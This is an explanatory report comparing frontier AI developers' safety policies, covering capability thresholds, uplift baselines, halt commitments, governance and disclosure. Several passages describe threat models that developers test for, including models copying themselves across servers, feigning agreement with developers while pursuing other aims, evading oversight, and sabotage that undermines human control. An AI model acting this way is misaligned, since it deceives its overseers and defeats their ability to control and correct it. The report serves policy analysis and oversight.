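# How frontier AI developers' voluntary safety policies differ: risk thresholds, evaluations, halt commitments and disclosure

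## What frontier safety policies are and how they began

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a frontier AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and reduce severe risks from its models. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Each company writes, revises and names its own policy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The policies mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that its makers can no longer control.

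### The if-then design

Most of these policies are conditional. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The idea comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal by METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals. One of its examples, about biological weapons, introduces most of the vocabulary.

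A frontier safety policy starts with a plausible route to harm, which specialists call a threat model. For example, a person with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a lack of that training is one of the things stopping other would-be attackers. A language model that walked them through the laboratory protocols in detail would lower that barrier.

The developer then names the ability that a model would need to make the path possible. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer considers that a model needs stronger safeguards. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI places one threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. The word "counterfactual" excludes help such as reciting a textbook, which an attacker could find in a library.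 The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, compared with a stated baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the set of tools available in 2021, so help that people could already get from a 2024 chatbot still counts as uplift. A company might instead assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose, and could then judge the same model to be of little concern.

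An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers gave it poor instructions and no tools. Testers therefore need elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during an evaluation. Safety policies depend on evaluations, but METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science was very new. Nobody could promise tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms.

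If the testers do find the ability, the developer in METR's example must ensure that users, including its own staff, cannot get help with a bioweapon from the model, and that nobody can steal the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and a thief who has them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Both protections are safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against theft.

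The response to inadequate safeguards depends on which ones have failed. A developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model. A commitment not to release a model until stated conditions are met is a deployment halt. METR's example extends it to internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Withholding a model does little to prevent theft, so a developer that cannot protect the weights should secure them as far as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security has improved. This is a development halt, a commitment to stop training or further developing a model until stated conditions are met. For some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought that adequate protections might be very far off, and that a policy might have to commit the developer to an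 indefinite pause.

The same steps apply to other dangers. Besides biological weapons, the most common threat models in the published policies are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other dangers sooner. Some developers also test whether a model can copy itself across servers and keep running there, manipulate people on a large scale, or feign agreement with its developers' aims while pursuing others. Cohere and NVIDIA depart from the pattern by including more ordinary harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

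METR's case for the design was partly political. It argued that people who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think that worry is premature could both agree to it, because development would stop only where tests found a dangerous ability. METR noted that this holds only if the tests are accurate enough. The design also requires a company to decide in advance which abilities it could not handle, and therefore which protections to work on first.

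METR allowed an exception to address the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. Such a provision, which makes a company's own safeguards or halts depend on what its rivals do, is called a competitor clause. Under METR's version, a developer might in some scenarios continue its work if it believed its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including lobbying hard for regulation. The clause was demanding because the developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

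### From a proposal to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* gives 19 September 2023 as the publication date of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy built on METR's idea. METR's own proposal is dated a week later, 26 September, but METR had already been consulting with several parties about such policies. Anthropic said its policy's most notable feature was perhaps a commitment to pause scaling, delay new releases or do both whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

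On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies pledged to publish safety policies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China among the signatories. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies by the time of the summit, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024).

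The main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has the details. Each company undertook to:

- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
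- describe the safeguards that would keep risks within those thresholds, and the process it would follow if a model reached them;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would suffice;
- assign staff and resources to all this, report publicly on how it was going, and explain what part outsiders played, if any.

This is the if-then design in diplomatic language, and it includes both kinds of halt. It also leaves the companies discretion in several places. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge whether their models stay below them. They may define a threshold by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can both keep the commitments with thresholds that nobody can compare. They may withhold information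 where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The commitments are also voluntary, with no penalty for a company that breaks them. But critics can point to a line near the end, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

### Which companies have a policy

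The Seoul deadline prompted more developers to publish policies. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve, up from the original three. The UK government had meanwhile added names to the list of signatories, bringing it to twenty. When METR counted again in December 2025, it still found twelve policies.

| | Original signatories (May 2024) | Later signatories | Not signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
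| Policy published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA | |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | | |
| No policy published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, Minimax | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

Most of the table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of which developers have published which policies. IBM and Samsung share a separate row because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

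The most recent check covers fewer companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, examined nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The same five developers as before had policies, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a policy two years later, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. The latest full count therefore remains twelve, though companies keep revising their policies. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and five of its versions date from that year.

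Most of the companies missing from the table are Chinese. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign at first, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation of the whole effort. It did not attribute their absence only to lack of interest, since the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

Some developers are now legally required to have a safety policy. California's SB 53 requires those with yearly revenue above $500 million and models above a set amount of training computation to publish a policy and comply with it (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar law in New York, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI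 Act by following a Code of Practice that includes a written safety framework.

### What there is to compare

These policies often promise different things under the same headings, which a regulator or board member comparing two of them may miss. The same model, with the same test results, could trigger new safeguards at one company and an ordinary release at another. Where the law holds a company to its own policy, looser wording also means a lighter duty. Loose wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of all twelve policies, found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

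The policies differ mainly in four ways, starting with their thresholds. In December 2025, by METR's count, nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds; Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's did not. The count doesn't measure how firmly each policy commits the company to using its thresholds. xAI's policy is among the nine, for example, but it introduced its thresholds as ones that the company "may utilize".

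Evaluations differ in what the developer tests, when it tests, and how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities. Only seven of the twelve policies committed the developer to eliciting a model's full abilities. A developer that hasn't made this commitment can follow its policy and still miss the ability it was testing for.

The policies differ considerably in their halt commitments despite their shared origins. Six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had them for deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for development only, and Cohere for neither. By mid-2026, however, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them through competitor clauses.

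Disclosure covers what a company tells people outside it, usually through a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model about its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models. Some companies also undergo external review, in which an outside body assesses their risk analysis. All twelve policies had some provision for accountability, but METR's definition of that element requires only an intention to set up oversight.

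## Finding which text applies to a company

Comparing companies' policies fairly requires finding the text that applies to each. This can be hard because one developer may have two safety documents, several versions of each, and blog posts describing practices that appear in neither. Most of these difficulties arise with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Voluntary policies and legal documents

OpenAI has two documents with similar names. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in version 2, is its voluntary policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, meets legal duties, serving both as the safety policy that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety policy OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice. When it announced the legal document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most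 serious risks, including for practices that go beyond the law. The voluntary policy therefore still applies, and a reviewer needs to read both documents.

The two documents set very different thresholds for catastrophe. The Preparedness Framework reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A poisoning that killed 300 people would meet the legal definition but fall well short of the voluntary one. OpenAI says it set the voluntary threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

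The two documents also list different dangers. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal document covers cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide remedies. Manipulation appeared in the legal document a year later, although OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Someone who read only the voluntary policy would conclude that OpenAI had no framework for manipulation.

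Where the legal document and the Preparedness Framework overlap, their wording can be nearly identical, which makes it easy to attribute one document's commitments to the other. The legal document's top two tiers for biological weapons repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, while the legal document attaches no such requirement to its top tier.

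Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separate from the compliance frameworks it uses for laws such as SB 53. The policy defines catastrophic risk without numbers, as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and not as any statute defines it. It is unclear whether an attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify. Anthropic is more specific about one danger, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

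### The version in force

Anthropic's policy has changed quickly. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, took effect on 24 February 2026. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 followed on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, with mostly small edits but some important ones.

The best example is the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to mark the point where AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. One way to reach it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers of version 3.0 could take this to mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the input to research need not double the output. Version 3.1 uses the first meaning.

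Version 3.4 also addressed the case in which AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it, so that overall progress looks unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as doubling, because the offsetting forces might well continue and the trend might never accelerate. The choice is defensible, but it means that AI could contribute a great deal to research without the company crossing the threshold by this route.

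The definition also affects other parts of the policy. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. That label helps determine when a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer, and when two commitments to delay development apply. When Anthropic edited the definition, it changed when these provisions apply without rewording them.

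Other revisions changed the oversight and disclosure of risk reports. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public risk report. It also narrows internal access to fully unredacted reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made this change because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive.

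A company's summary of a revision is a poor substitute for the revised text. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it described the edits as mostly clarifications, with "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. Readers can check most of Anthropic's minor revisions in the marked-up comparisons it publishes. Each decision should be judged against the version in effect on the day it was made, so a risk report from June 2026 falls under version 3.3, which has a looser rule on redactions.

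It is hard to tell which text applies to OpenAI because the company has announced a revision. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level of capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

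On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the company's page on the April 2025 framework. That framework, Version 2, is the text to quote until a dated replacement appears, and it is worth checking for one each time.

In the meantime OpenAI has set out much of its newer practice in blog posts. In August, it said it now required automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described precautions for research, internal deployment and public release. Such posts are good evidence of what a company was doing on a given date, but weaker evidence of a standing commitment, because they have no version numbers and no rules for changing them.

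### Which models and stages count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, and an existing model under significantly different conditions, such as a release of its weights. A smaller model derived from one that fell below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards. In unclear cases, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

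Models still in training are a harder case. OpenAI commits to assessing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. This commitment depends heavily on the forecasts, though the company did apply the framework to Astra during development.

OpenAI's requirements for internal deployment depend on the type of risk. If a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the High threshold for biology, it requires protection against theft, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. At the High threshold for AI self-improvement, it requires only protection against theft, although the company itself is the most likely user of a model that speeds up AI research.

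The legal document covers less of OpenAI's internal use of models than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies OpenAI's risk process to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. Its coverage also depends on legal definitions that involve the amount of computation used in training, while the Preparedness Framework has no such cut-off.

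Anthropic's policy covers models through periodic risk reports, each of which must include every publicly deployed model. A report must also include an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. The test for internal models does not include biological weapons, so a model that was far better than its predecessors only at weapons biology could stay out of the reports until its release.

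### How firmly the words bind

Anthropic's policy says the company "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, a promise that anyone can check against the publication dates. Other parts of the policy use softer wording. Anthropic "will work toward" a practice of external review and "will aim to" minimise redactions, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, explicitly not as hard commitments. Listing all of these as promises would overstate the policy.

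Some commitments are firmly worded but set a loose standard. OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but adds that they are not a definitive checklist. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That reading seems right, because two people could accept the same test results but disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently small, and the framework gives no way to settle it.

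OpenAI's legal document is no firmer than its voluntary framework on the use of outside experts. In the legal document, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek their input. In the voluntary framework, it says that it will work with third parties to test a model's capabilities if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of reading systematic in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They drew on affordance theory, which studies what a tool or rule makes easier or harder for its users, to classify whether a text requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows a given action. They compared the framework with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, and found that the framework requested evaluation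 of only a small minority of those risks. They also found that it encouraged OpenAI to deploy models with what they called "Medium" capabilities for enabling severe harm, and allowed the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The finding about the chief executive is the most important, and anyone can confirm it from the framework's appendix on decision-making. The findings about coverage and the "Medium" label are less telling. Low coverage was almost guaranteed, because a general catalogue includes many harms that OpenAI deliberately left out of a policy about mass casualties. OpenAI had removed the "Medium" label in version 2 because it played no part in the company's decisions. The paper's title accurately describes what the text guarantees, but a company can do more than its text requires.

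### Who decides and who may change the text

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group's participation. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

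Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same process, so the chief executive can approve a new version on the group's recommendation without a prior board vote. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the legal document. They present material changes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

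Anthropic's policy is harder to change than to apply. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve risk reports and the plans that depend on them, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy itself, but the board must approve them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

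The people who carry out a procedure can change while its text stays the same. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Current documents

METR's *Published company policies* is a good starting point for finding the latest texts from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The table lists the current documents for OpenAI and Anthropic.

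| Document | Version and date | Harm in view | Who decides on a model | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Version 2, 15 April 2025; OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
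| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Published 28 May 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | As in the Preparedness Framework; the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes | Legal team runs the process; two boards oversee material changes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems; no figures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is central | Board, in consultation with the trust |

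## Comparing the risk thresholds

To set a threshold, a company has to choose a danger, decide who the model would be helping, and specify how much help is too much and what baseline to measure it against. Companies that agree on the danger can still classify the same model differently if they disagree on the other choices.

### Which dangers the policies cover

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus that safety policies should cover cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The current policies reflect this consensus on chemical and biological weapons but differ a good deal on the other risks.

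The table compares the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's legal document. "Under study" means the company is researching the danger but has not yet described a level that triggers safeguards in the usual way.

| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (15 April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Meta, version 2 (7 April 2026) | Microsoft (February 2026) |
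|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under study | Threshold | Under study | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control | Threshold, under autonomy |
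| Misalignment or loss of control | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | Threshold | Under study |
| Manipulation | None | None | Threshold, exploratory | Scams only, under cyber | Under study |

Several of these entries differ from the list that METR published in December 2025, which many readers still use. METR recorded Meta as covering only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. That was correct for the first version of Meta's policy, from February 2025, but the second version added loss of control. Microsoft has since added loss of control and manipulation. METR listed cyber operations and all four types of CBRN weapons for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons.

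Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold at which hacking ability requires stronger safeguards, which is the most surprising gap in the table. An Anthropic model could reach expert-level hacking ability without crossing any of the policy's thresholds, unless that ability also made sabotage or automated research more likely. Anthropic says it handles other risks elsewhere, including through its usage policy.

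Meta and OpenAI leave nuclear weapons out, arguing that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, which a chatbot cannot supply. OpenAI adds that nobody can study the subject fully without classified information.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to agree on how harm from manipulation would unfold, but only Google DeepMind still has a threshold for it. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, fits the last criterion poorly because a campaign to change people's beliefs works slowly and society can respond. Google DeepMind keeps manipulation in its framework, with a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably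 result in severe harm. It also notes that this harm would come more slowly and that social defences could work, so it recommends only moderate security for these models.

Regulation is now bringing manipulation back into policies that lacked it. Microsoft added it in an update prompted by the EU Code of Practice and new laws in California and New York. OpenAI's legal document sets risk tiers for it. The framework xAI (2026) issued on 30 June follows the EU code and lists harmful manipulation alongside offensive cybersecurity and loss of control. xAI's August 2025 framework had two headings, malicious use and loss of control.

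Thresholds for misaligned AI differ in kind. Anthropic's depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A company could therefore push an unchanged model over the threshold just by giving it more access.

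Google DeepMind's threshold is based on the model's abilities. It applies if the model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Because doubt is enough to meet the threshold, a company with poor tests should reach it sooner. Meta's thresholds concern its own means of control, and cover AI that would leave Meta unable to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor the model in operation.

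METR's December list is still the best guide to the smaller developers' policies, though some may have been revised since. Amazon covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while G42 covered only biology and cyberattacks. Magic, which builds coding models, listed cyberattacks, AI research and self-replication, with biological weapons as a possible fourth. Naver used the broad categories of misuse and loss of control. NVIDIA included manipulation. Cohere used none of the usual catastrophic categories and concentrated on harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation.

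### One biological model under five policies

The best way to see how the definitions differ is to apply them to the same case. Our example is a hypothetical model that can guide someone with a bachelor's degree in biology through making and spreading a known biological agent capable of killing very large numbers of people. The model gives advice but cannot operate a laboratory or help anyone design a new agent, and it has no safeguards yet. We assume for now that its help is substantial by any standard.

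| Company | Classification | Wording that applies, in summary | What the next level up would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over the threshold for known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy a potentially catastrophic weapon | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High | Gives a novice meaningful help that enables the creation of a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing production without people |
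| Google DeepMind | Critical level, if the added harm is severe | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | There is no higher level |
| Microsoft | High | Gives a medium-skilled actor meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known threat | Significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled actor, or helping an expert with a highly dangerous new threat |
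| Meta | High | Is a material factor in a low- or moderate-skill group's success at complex biological work | Being essential to an attack, with no way to mitigate the risk, or creating the danger during development |

All five companies would therefore have to treat the model as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly finds that published biosafety thresholds are mostly slight variations on one core threshold. But the companies use different labels, so a model that Google calls "critical" and one that OpenAI calls "high" might have identical biological capabilities.

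The policies also classify the person in the example differently. OpenAI would call the graduate a novice, its term for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft gives a science education as its example of medium skill. If the model could give the same help to someone with no scientific training, Microsoft would raise its rating to Critical, while OpenAI would leave it at High.

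The policies would disagree in other ways if the model's abilities were slightly different. If it could help the graduate grow the agent but not spread it, it would stay at High under OpenAI's definition, which requires only the creation of a threat. Read literally, Anthropic's and Microsoft's definitions would not be met, because Anthropic's includes deployment and Microsoft's includes delivery. If the model could instead run laboratory equipment and make the known agent with no human involvement, OpenAI would class it as Critical if the agent was a regulated one, even though the model could not design anything new. OpenAI's two levels therefore do not simply separate known threats from new ones.

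Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to apply from outside. It depends on the attacker's resources and on the expected harm in certain "reference scenarios", which the definition does not describe. The user's education and whether the agent is new do not affect it. If the harm would be significant but not severe, the model reaches only a lower "tracked" level. Google DeepMind had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added tracked levels below some of them.

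Meta's wording does not exactly cover an unskilled group with a high-impact weapon. It pairs people of low or moderate skill with "medium-impact" weapons, and highly skilled groups with high-impact weapons. The missing case would be worse than the first pairing, and Meta would surely count it. The second version of Meta's policy also lowered the main standard. The earlier standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the model was an essential factor. Now it is enough for the model to "substantially contribute", so Meta can no longer argue for a lower rating on the grounds that the attacker might have managed with a good tutor instead.

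All five distinguish this model from one that designs new weapons, but they describe that ability differently too. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which it revised in May 2026, requires that a model let a well-funded team that includes people with recent doctorates do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. OpenAI's Critical definition requires only that the model enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives an expert meaningful uplift with any new CBRN threat, and Critical if the threat is highly dangerous.

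### How the baseline changes the answer

The example assumed that the model's help was substantial by any standard, but how much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Microsoft compares it with currently available tools and information, including models whose weights anyone can download. Under Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

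Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has a baseline, which the company suggests could be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline, so the company must decide what "significantly help" is relative to, and readers would need to check each risk report for the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the graduate has a 5% chance of making the agent without AI, 8% with the best models of 2023 and 27% with models anyone can download today. The new model raises the chance to 30%.

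| Comparison | Chance before | Chance with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | About 5% | 30% | About 25 points |
| Best models of 2023 (Anthropic, for new weapons only) | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Models available today (Microsoft, Meta's uplift studies) | 27% | 30% | 3 points |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind get nearly the same answer because the language models of 2021 were weak. Both companies would have good reason to call a model dangerous. Microsoft and Meta could conclude from the same evidence that the model adds little risk.

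A baseline that moves with the market has a serious weakness, because it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If various companies released ten models one after another, and each added three points to what the last one made possible, together they would take the graduate from 5% to 35%. None would look dangerous compared with its predecessor, so each company using the moving baseline could truthfully report a small effect while the total risk kept growing. A fixed baseline would capture the whole increase.

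The case for the moving baseline is that refusing to release a model does little good if attackers can download an equivalent. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model is far better than the tools of 2021, nearly all of them will exceed the threshold, so it will be of little use in deciding which one deserves most attention.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly answer this by using the two comparisons at different stages. They classify a model against the fixed baseline, then take other companies' models into account when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This seems better because the public can learn that a model is dangerous even if the company then argues that releasing it would change little. Meta's position is less clear. Its framework covers a catastrophe only if nobody could cause it without general-purpose AI, which is close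 to Google DeepMind's baseline, but in uplift studies as Meta defines them, the control group has existing AI. A reviewer should ask which comparison Meta used for a particular result.

### Thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

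A model can also reach the Critical level, which OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026, in two ways. The first is that, given suitable tools but no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-protected critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that it can invent and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI worries about both abilities because they could let one person, or the model itself, cause a catastrophe, and because defenders cannot easily predict new methods.

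Microsoft puts less weight on autonomy than OpenAI does. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. A model that coached an amateur through every step could therefore reach Microsoft's Critical level but not OpenAI's, because a person would still be carrying out the steps.

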